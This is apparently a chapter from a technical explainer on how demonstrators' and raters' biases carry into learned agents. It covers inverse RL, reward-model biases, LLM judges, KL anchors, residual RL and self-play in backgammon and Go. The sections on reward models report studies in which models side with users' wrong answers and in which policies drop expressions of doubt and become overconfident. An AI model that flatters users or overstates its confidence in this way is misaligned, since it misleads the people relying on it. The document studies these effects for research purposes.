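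However, all four learners used a neural network that only approximates planning. For an optimal demonstrator, Shah and colleagues got 98.1% with an exact planner and about 87% with the learned planners. The exact planner also got between 87.5% and 98.9% for the five biased demonstrators without added noise, even though it treated them as optimal. In these cases the approximation lowered performance more than the wrong assumption about bias did. With noisy demonstrators the exact planner did much worse, reaching only 8.7% in two cases.

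These were small simulated tasks, and the learners relied on each demonstrator having the same bias in every task. Still, knowing some of the rewards would help with the delivery program. If the developer knows that only steps matter in some buildings, the learner can detect that waiting there lowers the program's reward, and can attribute the waiting to the planner. Some of those buildings must have blocked corridors, or the bias won't appear.

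Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep many possible rewards instead of choosing one. Their method collects rewards under which the expert does well but not necessarily best. It then trains a policy to minimize its largest shortfall under any of them. They report better results than standard imitation methods on complex tasks and when the environment changes.

The delivery robot's choice depends on the largest fine in the collection. If the true fine is zero, waiting wastes 48 steps. If the fine is $F$, the door route is $F - 48$ worse than waiting. A robot that must choose one or the other would use the door only if the largest fine were below 96. The program's behaviour fits any larger fine equally well, so the developer still has to set the upper limit.

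### Ranked demonstrations

A developer can also rank demonstrations from worst to best. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) trained a network to give a higher total reward to whichever of two demonstrations ranked higher, then trained an agent on that reward. The reward doesn't have to make the best demonstration look optimal, so the agent can continue the trend of improvement beyond it.

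For each of eight Atari games, the researchers ranked 12 demonstrations from partly trained agents by their true scores. The new agent beat the best demonstration in seven games. Each score below is the best average from three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

The success in Q\*bert is hard to interpret because the learned reward predicted true scores poorly, yet the agent scored points with a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner. The rankings were correct, so this error came from generalising from too few examples, not from the expert.

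The method depends on a ranking that reflects the real goal. In a simulated hopping task, Brown and colleagues introduced errors by randomly swapping neighbours in the ranking, and found that the method tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. This gives little evidence of how it would handle a ranker who makes the same mistake every time. They also collected rankings from online workers, who ranked 63% to 88% of pairs correctly depending on the game, and the agent still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

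Ranking the delivery program's rounds by duration would put every open round above every blocked one, so the learned reward could treat waiting as bad. The ranking would contain no evidence about doorways, because the program never enters one. Adding a single clumsy delivery through the side door, ranked above waiting, would provide some evidence. If the program's author did the ranking and put that delivery last, the learned reward would again penalize doorways.

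### How a preference for length becomes reward

Reward models for chatbots, which predict which of two answers people prefer, usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula. It is the Boltzmann formula with two options:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward that the model gives an answer. Brown and colleagues used the same formula for their ranked demonstrations.

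Suppose that when two answers are equally good but one is 200 words longer, raters choose the longer one 73% of the time. The formula converts 73% into a reward difference of $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1, so each extra 100 words adds 0.5 to the reward. Suppose the raters also prefer a correct answer to a wrong one of the same length 88% of the time, which gives a reward difference of about 2. If the two effects simply add up, a wrong answer with 600 extra words scores $3 - 2 = 1$ point more than a short correct one. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would make the 0.5 estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

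Training then makes the preference stronger. A common method maximises the reward minus a KL anchor, which penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the policy that results if training succeeds completely:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ is the strength of the anchor. Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to write either of two answers, and one scores 1 point more because of its length. With $\beta = 1$ the trained policy writes the longer one 73% of the time, like the raters. With $\beta = 0.1$ it writes the shorter one about once in 22,000 attempts.

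*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) uses the same split into a quality score and a constant times length. To reduce length bias, it balances the lengths of the training examples and adds a length term to the reward model's training. The length term is meant to let the quality score fit quality alone.

### Biases in current reward models

Length is one of several surface features that can earn reward. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five reward models, four of which were at or near the top of a standard ranking.

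- **Length.** An older model preferred wordy answers. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove this preference, had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.
- **Uncertainty.** When a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one dropped by an average of 22.6%.
- **Agreement with the user.** On questions that a model otherwise judged correctly, it sided with a user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.
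- **Writing style.** Rewards correlated weakly with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The average correlation was about 0.1, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 for some of them.

To correct a bias, the researchers compared a reward model's internal activity on answers with and without the feature behind the bias, such as long and short correct answers to the same question. They averaged the differences to get a direction, which they removed from the activity before the model computed its reward. Each corrected model then chose the best of 64 answers. On general questions, the average link between reward and length among answers to the same question fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The accuracy of the chosen answers to mathematics questions rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

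The correction also reduced the penalty for expressing doubt in all five models. The corrected models still scored direct answers higher on questions they judged correctly, and scored answers that expressed doubt higher on questions they judged wrongly. But the correction couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these rewards.

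### What happens to the trained policy

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, an overlapping group of researchers (Lamparth and colleagues) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on one of the newer reward models, subtracting a penalty for length from the reward. They did four training runs at each of three penalty strengths, one of which was zero.

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
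|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that expressions of doubt add words and that reward models already score them lower, so a length penalty makes the policy more likely to drop them. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have thought the correction had worked.

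Correcting a reward model for a bias can also fail to remove that bias. One published method reduced the average correlation between reward and answer length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all questions pooled together. But a policy chooses between answers to the same question, and when answers were compared within single questions from a general set, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. In three of them, this bias was stronger than the original one, whichever direction the original had taken.

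Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction of a biased reward from one that moves the bias elsewhere or goes too far, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Their proof uses four starting policies for which every such score is identical but training has different results. To check a correction, a developer therefore has to train a policy with the corrected reward, or at least use it to select answers, and measure features other than the one the correction targeted. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all the evidence needed, and even complete evidence would cover only the features someone thought to measure.

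*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) measured how closely a policy follows a bias in its reward. It turned the score of a critic, a network that estimates how well an attempt is going, into a reward for mathematical reasoning. The raw score favoured short answers. Policies trained with four strengths of correction for this bias changed their answer lengths by −35%, −4%, +13% and +34%, and these changes were strongly correlated with the strength of the correction (0.983).

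The policy trained with the full correction gave the longest answers, but it also scored 29.2 on a 2026 mathematics competition, compared with 25.0 for a standard method trained on every label. A change in length alone therefore doesn't show that a correction has failed. The experiment does show that the bias reached the policy, because the policy's behaviour changed when the researchers varied the bias.

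### Language models as judges

A language model that judges answers in place of people is a proxy expert, and it may favour its own writing.

An AI judge's own answers may win often because they are better, so a high win rate doesn't prove that the judge favours itself. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, instead compares how a judge ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank that same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced this bias by about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection.

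The outside judges can have faults too. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses three other language models as its standard and acknowledges that stronger ones might measure more accurately. It finds that a judge's style and later training data affect how much it favours itself, and that changing them can reduce the bias.

Judges also favour models that learned from them. *Preference Leakage* (2025) trained student models on 30,000 examples, of which 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% came from a single language model and the rest from people or various other models. A judge related to that language model favoured the students more as the share rose, with no threshold below which the effect disappeared. A developer who uses one model both to write training data and to judge the result may therefore see progress that an unrelated judge would not.

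These experiments measure judges' verdicts, not policies trained on them, but the length results suggest what would happen in training. If a judge adds 0.5 points for its own style, it prefers that style in 62% of comparisons between equally good answers. Under the formula above with $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy would use the style more than 99% of the time. Fein and colleagues raise a similar concern about reward models that favour the style of the model they were built from. A direct test would train two copies of the same policy, one with a related judge and one with an unrelated judge, and have people compare the answers.

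### Rubrics written by experts

A rubric is a list of criteria, often written by a human specialist, that a judge checks one by one. The number of criteria met can serve as a reward. Using a rubric gives the judge less freedom, but it adds the specialist's blind spots. If a rubric for medical advice doesn't mention drug interactions, an answer gains nothing by warning about one. If the rubric also awards a point for being brief, training may teach the agent to leave the warning out.

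A rubric doesn't necessarily correct the judge either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges favoured themselves at least as much without a rubric as with one. The paper also cites earlier work by Pombal and colleagues in which the bias persisted with fully objective criteria. The judge still decides what counts as meeting each criterion.

### Scripted teachers with built-in errors

With human raters, researchers don't know the true reward, so they can't tell exactly which errors reach the agent. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) replaced the rater with a program that uses the true reward to choose between two short clips of the agent's behaviour, and makes errors the researchers control. They trained a reward model on the program's choices and trained the agent on that reward model. They then divided the agent's true return by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward.

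Each teacher differed from a perfect teacher in one property. One chose according to the Boltzmann formula, and another gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. A third skipped pairs in which both clips were poor, and a fourth called similar clips equal. A short-sighted teacher gave each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one, so the end of a clip counted most.

Lee and colleagues trained agents on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. The agents did fairly well when the teacher's answers were correct, including when it skipped pairs or declared ties, but often did badly when it made random errors. Random errors average out only with enough answers, and the teacher answered a limited number of questions.

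The short-sighted teacher is closer to a biased expert. In a 20-step clip, a loss of 3 points at the first step counts as only 0.4, so the teacher prefers that clip to one that loses 1 point at the last step. But the reward model doesn't receive a step's position in the clip. If the same situation appears early in some clips and late in others, part of this bias may average out, like the date-dependent steering error in the first section.

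None of these teachers consistently dislikes one kind of action, the error behind the doorway rule. The design would make the effect of that error easy to test. A researcher could subtract a fixed amount from the score of every clip that includes a doorway, train an agent on the resulting choices, and compare it with an agent whose teacher has no such dislike.

These results might not carry over to people, though. *Preference Transformer* (2023) compared scripted teachers with human ones and found that the two disagreed on some pairs of clips. On some easy tasks, standard methods did better with scripted teachers than with human ones. A method that copes with a programmed error may therefore still fail with a human rater.

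## Whether training on the real task removes the expert's bias

When the task itself supplies the reward, the delivery robot loses 12 points by taking the door route and 60 by waiting, regardless of what the program's author thought about doorways. The program's error can still persist if the training scheme changes which policy scores best, or if the robot never tries the door and so never learns how many points that route loses.

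Developers use an expert as a guide in four main ways. They start the learner as a copy of the expert, penalise it for acting differently from the expert, let it add a limited correction to the expert's action, or let the expert act part of the time.

### Starting from a copy

In a warm start, the developer trains a copy of the expert by behaviour cloning, then trains it further with reinforcement learning on the task's reward. That reward doesn't depend on the expert, so the policy that maximises it is the best one for the task. Whether the learner finds that policy depends on how often the copy does something the expert wouldn't.

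Suppose the copy assigns a 1% probability to each of the three steps that the program would never take, two up to the side door and one into the doorway. For simplicity, treat a blocked round as one choice between the door and waiting. The copy then uses the door in one blocked round in a million. Only 2% of rounds are blocked, so it takes about 50 million rounds on average to use the door for the first time. In policy-gradient methods, the average update towards using the door is also proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of using it. At one in a million, this update is about 250,000 times smaller than at 50%.

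The probability that a copy takes an action it needs can also be exactly zero. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) analyse a copy that sets its probabilities by counting actions in the recordings, so it never takes an action missing from them. They construct tasks in which, with too few demonstrations, at least half of such copies lack an action they need. No amount of further practice can bring those copies up to the demonstrator's level.

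Adding random actions fixes this, but it also makes the copy perform worse in situations it handles well, so a good copy can tolerate very little randomness. If the delivery copy picks one of its five actions at random on 1% of steps, and waits wherever a random move leaves it, it goes through the doorway less than once in 5,000 blocked rounds.

Wagenmaker and colleagues instead widen the copy's choices only where it has little data. In the simplest case, the copy starts its counts with one imaginary example of each action, like the learner in the section on copying. With five possible actions and two recorded examples, an action the expert never took still gets a probability of 14%. On a simulated lifting task, widening the choices raised the success rate after 1,000 practice attempts from 59.4% to 74.2% with one fine-tuning method. On a can-moving task, the success rate rose from 70.3%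 to 75.0%.

This helps more with missing data than with inherited errors. The recordings of the delivery program waiting are plentiful and consistent, so the copy is unlikely to try the door. The theoretical guarantee covers only actions that the demonstrator sometimes takes.

Some developers reduce exploration on purpose. *The One RING* (2024) trains a navigation policy on expert paths in simulated houses and then trains it further with reinforcement learning. It switches off the usual bonus for varied actions so that the policy doesn't forget what it copied. This also preserves the expert's bad habits.

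### Copying planners, explorers and people

Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *PIRLNav*, tested whether the choice of expert still matters after reinforcement learning. A virtual robot has 500 steps to find an object, such as a bed, in a house it hasn't seen before. They trained copies on three kinds of demonstration:

- shortest paths, which a planner computed from a complete map
- frontier exploration, in which a program systematically visits unexplored areas until it detects the object, then walks to it
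- searches by people, who steered the robot using only its camera view

The datasets contained about the same number of steps, but the copies differed greatly in quality. To separate this difference from the effect of later training, the researchers also chose copies that each succeeded in about 48% of attempts in a set of training houses. They then trained each copy with a reward only for success.

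| Source of demonstrations | Full copy, new houses | Matched copy, training houses | Matched copy after reinforcement learning, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 6.4% | about 48% | 43.6% |
| Frontier exploration | 44.9% | about 48% | 51.3% |
| People | 64.1% | about 48% | 66.1% |

Reinforcement learning recovered much of the performance lost by copying shortest paths, but the robot first trained on human searches still did 22.5 percentage points better.

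Matching the copies' success rates in the training houses doesn't make them equally skilled, though. A shortest-path copy that succeeds in 48% of attempts there but rarely elsewhere has probably memorised the houses. In a memorised house, walking straight to the object works best, so the reward does little to teach the robot to search. This would explain why, after reinforcement learning, this robot did well in the training houses but much worse in new ones. Training on the real reward can't remove an error that doesn't lower the reward in the training situations.

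The researchers also tested the trained robots on episodes chosen to favour the scripted experts. For shortest paths, they kept episodes where the shortest-path copy succeeded and the human copy failed, or where both failed. The shortest-path copy succeeded in 5.2% of these and the human copy, by design, in none. After reinforcement learning, the shortest-path copy succeeded in 34.8% and the human copy in 57.2%. On episodes chosen in the same way for frontier exploration, the frontier copy rose from 26.3% to 43.0% and the human copy from 0% to 57.2%. The human copy therefore overtook both scripted copies, although some of its initial failures were probably bad luck, so part of its rise may have nothing to do with training.

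Later studies support parts of this result. *HM3D-OVON* (Yokoyama, Ramrakhya and colleagues, 2024) compared a shortest-path expert with a frontier-exploration expert on a harder version of the task with 379 kinds of object. For most training methods, success rates were 4.6 to 6.0 points higher with the exploring expert, but behaviour cloning followed by reinforcement learning stayed near 20% with either expert. The best network trained end to end used DAgger with the exploring expert, then reinforcement learning. The comparison did not include human demonstrations, so it doesn't test the most striking part of *PIRLNav*.

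The reward may have been part of the problem. Yokoyama and colleagues rewarded the robot for getting closer to the nearest matching object. The robot therefore loses reward when it checks a room in the wrong direction, even if it can't know where the object is. Ramrakhya and colleagues avoided this kind of reward because earlier work had found that it penalises exploration. A developer can therefore build the shortest-path expert's bias into the reward without using the expert.

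The strongest evidence on the other side is *SPOC* (Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), which trained a transformer to copy shortest paths in about 200,000 computer-generated houses, without reinforcement learning. The robot looked into rooms, explored and went back when it found nothing, though none of the recordings it learned from showed this. When the researchers told it where target objects appeared in its camera images, it found 85% of them, so most of its failures without that help came from not recognising objects.

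Yokoyama and colleagues say that their results contradict *SPOC*'s claim that shortest paths make better training data than exploration. Memory may be one reason for the disagreement, since *SPOC*'s network uses everything it has seen so far in the round, while theirs uses only the last 100 steps. The number of houses may matter too, since they trained in 145 and *SPOC* used 200,000. A network can't memorise 200,000 houses, so it has to learn where objects usually are and which places it has already ruled out.

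*X-NavDP* (2026) reports that most navigation policies based on diffusion models, which produce an action by gradually removing noise, still learn from the paths of an expert planner. It also finds that reinforcement learning can easily destabilise these policies. *From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train only the final part of a copied navigation network, and improved every metric it reported. These average results show that the robot navigates better, but not which of the expert's habits it has lost.

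### Protecting the copy from early mistakes

A warm start can also go wrong because the copy has no trained critic. Reinforcement learning uses the critic's estimates of future reward to decide which actions to make more likely, so an untrained critic can ruin a good copy within a few updates. Training the critic on the human recordings wouldn't help, because they contain only successes and would make it overestimate future reward.

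Ramrakhya and colleagues therefore froze the copy for the first 8 million steps and trained only the critic, using the copy's attempts. They then gradually let the policy change. The copy, trained on 20,000 human searches, initially succeeded in 52.0% of attempts. This procedure raised its success rate to 61.9%, while reinforcement learning without it reached only 53.6%. A developer who sees a result like 53.6% might conclude that the copy's errors are hard to remove when the problem is the critic.

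### KL anchors

A KL anchor keeps the learner close to the expert by changing which policy is best. From the learner's return, the developer subtracts $B$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its action probabilities and the expert's. In practice, a copy usually stands in for the expert. For a single choice, the best policy has the same form as for the chatbots in the previous section, with the expert as the starting policy:

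$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_E(a)\, e^{R(a)/B},$$

where $R(a)$ is the return that follows action $a$.

In a blocked round, the door returns −12 and waiting returns −60. If the expert gives the door a probability of one in a million, the trained robot's odds of using it are

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{door})}{\pi^*(\text{wait})} \approx 10^{-6} \times e^{48/B}.$$

With $B = 10$ the odds are about 0.00012, so the robot almost always waits. With $B = 2$ they are about 26,000, so it almost always uses the door. The two choices are equally likely when $B$ is about 3.5. If the expert's probability is exactly zero, the odds are zero for every positive $B$.

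Small errors are again harder to remove. Suppose the expert also makes a two-step detour in the open corridor and avoids it 1% of the time. At $B = 2$, the trained robot avoids the detour only about 3% of the time, although it uses the side door in nearly every blocked round. It avoids the detour more often than not only when $B$ is below about 0.43.

A developer can weaken the anchor during training. Ramrakhya and colleagues tried this by shrinking the penalty by 0.5% after every update, a scheme from an earlier method called VPT (video pretraining). If the delivery robot's $B$ started at 10 and shrank at that rate, the best policy would start to favour the door after about 210 updates and the shorter corridor path after about 630. In the object search, the agent trained with the shrinking anchor reached 59.7%, slightly less than the 61.9% reached without an anchor.

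The order of the two policies in the divergence also matters. The formula above penalises actions that the learner takes more often than the expert, with an infinite penalty for any action the expert never takes. Ramrakhya and colleagues write the VPT penalty with the policies in the opposite order, which mainly penalises the learner for dropping actions the expert takes. If the expert always waits, this version at $B = 10$ allows the robot to use the door 79% of the time, though the robot still has to discover that the door is worth using.

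### When the copy is too sure of itself

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, show that an anchor can be tightest where the copy knows least. They study actions that are continuous quantities, such as joint forces. The copy predicts an average action and a variance, which expresses how uncertain it is. When the learner's average action differs from the copy's, the main part of the penalty is

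$$B\,\frac{(\mu - \mu_E)^2}{2\sigma_E^2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ are the averages of the learner and the copy, and $\sigma_E^2$ is the copy's variance. For a difference of 0.1, this is $0.5B$ at a variance of 0.01 and $5B$ at a variance of 0.001.

Researchers found that neural networks trained to copy an expert often become more certain in situations far from the expert's recordings, when they should become less certain. Their variance falls almost to zero there, so the learner has to follow their bad guesses. These errors come from the copy rather than the expert, who never demonstrated them.

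Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. To isolate the effect of the variance, they compared anchor policies with the same average actions but different variances. Those average actions alone opened a door with a simulated hand in about 80% of attempts. After training, the learner succeeded in nearly 100% of attempts when the anchor used the Gaussian process's variance, but in at most 20% when it used variances from standard neural-network methods.

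Like the wider copies of Wagenmaker and colleagues, this method gives the learner freedom where data are scarce. It wouldn't make the delivery program freer to stop waiting, because data on waiting aren't scarce.

### Corrections and shared control

Under the third scheme, the expert proposes an action at every step and the learner adds an adjustment of limited size. Researchers call this residual reinforcement learning. If $a_E$ is the expert's action and $a_{\text{res}}$ the learner's adjustment, the agent executes

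$$a = \text{clip}(a_E + a_{\text{res}},\, -1,\, 1),$$

where "clip" means cutting the sum off at −1 and 1. An adjustment of 5% completely removes the bias of a controller that always pushes a valve 5% too far. The scheme works less well when the expert's action is far from the right one.

For example, suppose the program chooses the delivery robot's speed, and the learner can adjust that speed by at most 30% of full speed. If the program stands still in a blocked round, the learner can still move the robot to the doorway, in 10 steps instead of three. The program then takes it to the desk in another nine. But if the program drives away from doors at full speed, the learner can only slow the robot down, not turn it around.

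The fourth scheme lets the expert act part of the time. In jump-start reinforcement learning (JSRL), the expert controls the beginning of each round and the learner finishes it. The expert's share shrinks to zero over training. In a variant, the expert has full control for an initial period of training and is then removed. In imitation bootstrapped reinforcement learning (IBRL), the expert and the learner each propose an action at every step, and the agent takes the one its critic rates higher.

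None of these forms of shared control shows the delivery robot the door route. Under JSRL, if the program keeps control for more than 48 of the 60 steps in a blocked round, too few steps remain for the robot to take that route.

### Five methods with imperfect controllers

In May 2026, Berthelot and colleagues compared these methods using hand-engineered controllers as experts. They tested IBRL, the two versions of JSRL, residual learning and their own method, EDGE, which chooses randomly between the expert's action and the learner's, with a higher probability for the one the critic scores higher. All five used soft actor-critic as the underlying learning algorithm and trained for a million steps. The researchers ran each combination 100 times on three control tasks and 50 times on a running task.

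| | Aircraft flying a circle | Running cheetah | Glass furnace | Four water tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 4,766 | 291 | 4,315 | 246 |
| Learning with no expert | −6,099 | 666.9 | 5,406 | 243.1 |
| IBRL | 9,536 | 813.5 | 5,413 | 239.4 |
| JSRL, shrinking share | 9,291 | 817.5 | 5,405 | 239.0 |
| JSRL, expert first | 9,651 | 773.5 | 5,409 | 237.2 |
| Residual correction | 3,211 | 738.8 | 5,424 | 250.4 |
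| EDGE | 9,409 | 751.2 | 5,416 | 242.7 |

The aircraft task gives unusually good evidence that a learner can lose an expert's systematic error. The expert is a controller with fixed settings, which can't follow a circle well because the target direction keeps turning. The reward formula raises the accuracy of both altitude and radius to the tenth power, so an accuracy of 0.95 in either one cuts the reward by 40%. A learner that scores over 9,000 out of a possible 10,000 therefore can't have kept much of the controller's tracking error.

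But without the controller, learning failed completely on this task. A poor pilot soon crashes, which ends the round. The controller probably helped by keeping the aircraft in the air long enough for the learner to find out what worked, and it didn't need to fly well for that.

The controllers helped less on the other tasks. On the cheetah task, learners did 11% to 23% better than they did with no expert, and on the furnace task they did almost no better. On the water tank task, four of the five methods did slightly worse than learning with no expert.

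The paper's text and tables are inconsistent on these last two tasks. According to the text, no method using an expert beat learning alone by more than about 1% on either task, but in the table residual correction scored 250.4 on the water tanks and learning alone scored 243.1, a gain of 3%. The text also says that no method beat the controller on either task, but in the tables every method scored about 25% more than the furnace controller. The controllers' figures come from separate tests with only 16 to 20 runs, which may account for part of the difference.

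### How guidance fails

Berthelot and colleagues identify three ways in which guidance can fail.

The first, which they call a critic blind spot, affects IBRL. Whenever the critic rates the expert's action above the learner's, the agent takes the expert's action and records only what happens after that action. The critic's estimate for the learner's action therefore rests on old data or guesswork, but the learner still uses it to improve. Suppose the delivery robot's critic correctly rates waiting at −60 but wrongly rates the door at −70. The robot waits every time and never collects the evidence that would correct the −70.

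EDGE avoids this by sometimes executing the lower-rated action. If its setting for randomness were 10, it would choose the door in this example 27% of the time. (EDGE also lowers the ratings of actions that its critics disagree about, which this example leaves out.)

The evidence for this failure is mixed. On the water tanks, IBRL scored about 2% below learning alone (one-sided p = 0.031). The researchers found no such effect in the same test on the glass furnace, so they now expect the problem only when the controller's return is at least about 90% of what learning alone achieves.

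Residual correction fails when the controller's errors are larger than the permitted adjustment. Berthelot and colleagues use this to explain why residual correction scored 3,211 on the aircraft task, where the other guided methods all exceeded 9,000. But the learner could have matched the controller by making no adjustments, and the controller scored 4,766 in separate tests. The limit therefore doesn't explain why the learner did worse than its own expert, though the comparison is uncertain because the controller's results varied widely between runs.

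The same limit helps when the controller is already good. On the water tanks, residual correction performed as well as the controller at the first evaluation, while the other methods needed hundreds of thousands of steps to do so.

The third failure affects the version of JSRL in which the expert controls an initial period of training. The learner's memory fills with the expert's actions and their results, and then the expert's help ends. This version had the best score on the aircraft task with the normal controller. With a badly mistuned controller and 300,000 training steps, it scored −6,590, compared with −4,745 for EDGE. Both scores are very poor, so the test shows only that EDGE did less badly. On the cheetah task, the same version of JSRL lost most of its normal score, and no other guided method had a comparable drop.

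An early handover can hurt even when every reward in memory is correct. If the delivery program controls the robot first, the memory will contain hundreds of accurate records of a penalty of 60 for waiting, but no trip through the door to compare them with.

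## What agents trained without an expert found

If an expert's signal passes the expert's errors to an agent, agents trained without an expert should find things that expert-trained agents miss. Developers have built both kinds of agent for backgammon, Go and driving. Most of the agents without an expert learned by self-play, in which copies of one agent play each other, or drive on the same road, and learn from the results.

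### Backgammon openings

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, wrote one backgammon program that learned from an expert and another that learned without one. The earlier program, Neurogammon, learned from transcripts of 400 games that Tesauro played against himself, with his move treated as the correct one in every position. It won the 1989 International Computer Olympiad and played at a strong intermediate level.

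Its successor, TD-Gammon, played against itself and learned from who won. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains the method. The network estimates the expected result of a position, and the program picks the move that leads to the best estimate. After each move, training changes the network's weights $w$ by

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k,$$

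where $Y_t$ is the estimate at step $t$, $\alpha$ is a small constant, and $\nabla_w Y_k$ describes how the estimate at step $k$ depends on the weights. If the position turns out worse than the network expected, the update lowers the latest estimate and also, to a degree set by $\lambda$, the ones before it. At the end of the game the real result takes the place of $Y_{t+1}$. All the estimates therefore rest on the rules of backgammon, and nobody's opinion of a move enters the calculation.

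A backgammon network that started with random moves and received only the checker positions as input became about as good as Neurogammon after 200,000 games. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made input features, such as the strength of a blockade and the probability of being hit. TD-Gammon 1.0 and all later versions kept these features and played far better than Neurogammon.

| TD-Gammon version | Opponents | Games | Net points |
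|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Three leading players | 51 | −13 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 |
| 2.1 | Former world champion Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 |

TD-Gammon used human expertise as input rather than as the answers it was trained to match. If an input feature doesn't help predict who wins, training can reduce its influence to almost nothing, but the influence of a wrong label is harder to remove.

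TD-Gammon also changed expert opinion. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by slotting, which exposes a checker for the chance to build a strong position quickly. TD-Gammon rated splitting its two rearmost checkers more highly. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which the program played out both options, and splitting did better. A few top players tried splitting and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play.

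A network trained to predict the moves of those earlier experts would have learned to slot. But this doesn't explain the whole difference in strength between TD-Gammon and Neurogammon. TD-Gammon also learned from hundreds of thousands of games, compared with Neurogammon's 400, and from version 2.0 it searched ahead.

The learning rule may not explain much of the success either. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair produced a competitive player without it. They started with a network whose weights were all zero and improved it by simple hill-climbing, judging each change by playing versions of the network against each other.

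### Predicting human moves in Go

DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, first learned to predict human moves and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Zero, its successor, started with random moves and knew only the rules. The 2017 paper *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

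AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 score against AlphaGo Lee is weak evidence about the effect of training on human games. AlphaGo Zero also dropped some hand-engineered inputs and used one neural network where AlphaGo Lee had used two (DeepMind, 2017). In the paper's tests, merging the two networks and switching to a newer network design each added roughly 600 rating points. If those gains are additive, these two changes alone would give an expected score of 99.9%.

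In a much fairer comparison from the same paper, the researchers trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games. The network trained on human games predicted about 54% of the moves in a set of professional games, and the self-play network predicted about 49%. Yet the self-play network was the stronger player within its first 24 hours of training. Both players used the same kind of network and search, but self-play produced far more games than the human database contained.

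The better predictor of human moves could be the weaker player because predicting a person's mistake counts as a success. If professionals chose the best move in only half of all positions, a perfect player would predict their moves half the time. Prediction accuracy also gives every move equal weight, while a game's result may depend on two or three.

AlphaGo Zero does copy a teacher in one sense. For each move, a search explores about 1,600 continuations, guided by the network. Training then minimises

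$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log p(a),$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here $z$ is the actual result of the game, $v$ is the result the network predicted, $\pi(a)$ is the share of the search spent on move $a$, and $p(a)$ is the network's probability for that move. The second term is the behaviour-cloning loss with the search as the expert. This expert improves whenever the network does, and the results of finished games keep correcting the estimates that guide it. A database of human games stays as it is.

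### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals hardly ever play that early. Its network for predicting human moves gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo chose it anyway because its search was designed to find winning moves, and AlphaGo won the game.

An agreement reward would have punished this move severely. Suppose AlphaGo had maximised its probability of winning plus $B$ times the logarithm of the probability that a person would choose the move. Compared with a move that half of all players would choose, move 37 costs

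$$B\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.0001} \approx 8.5\,B.$$

If the move raised the probability of winning by, say, 5 percentage points, AlphaGo would have played it only with $B$ below about 0.006. If agreement had been the only reward, AlphaGo would never have played it.

AlphaGo first learned by imitating human players, so the move also shows that an agent that starts from imitation doesn't have to keep the expert's habits. The imitation network gave the move a tiny but nonzero probability, and the search could try it without risking a game.

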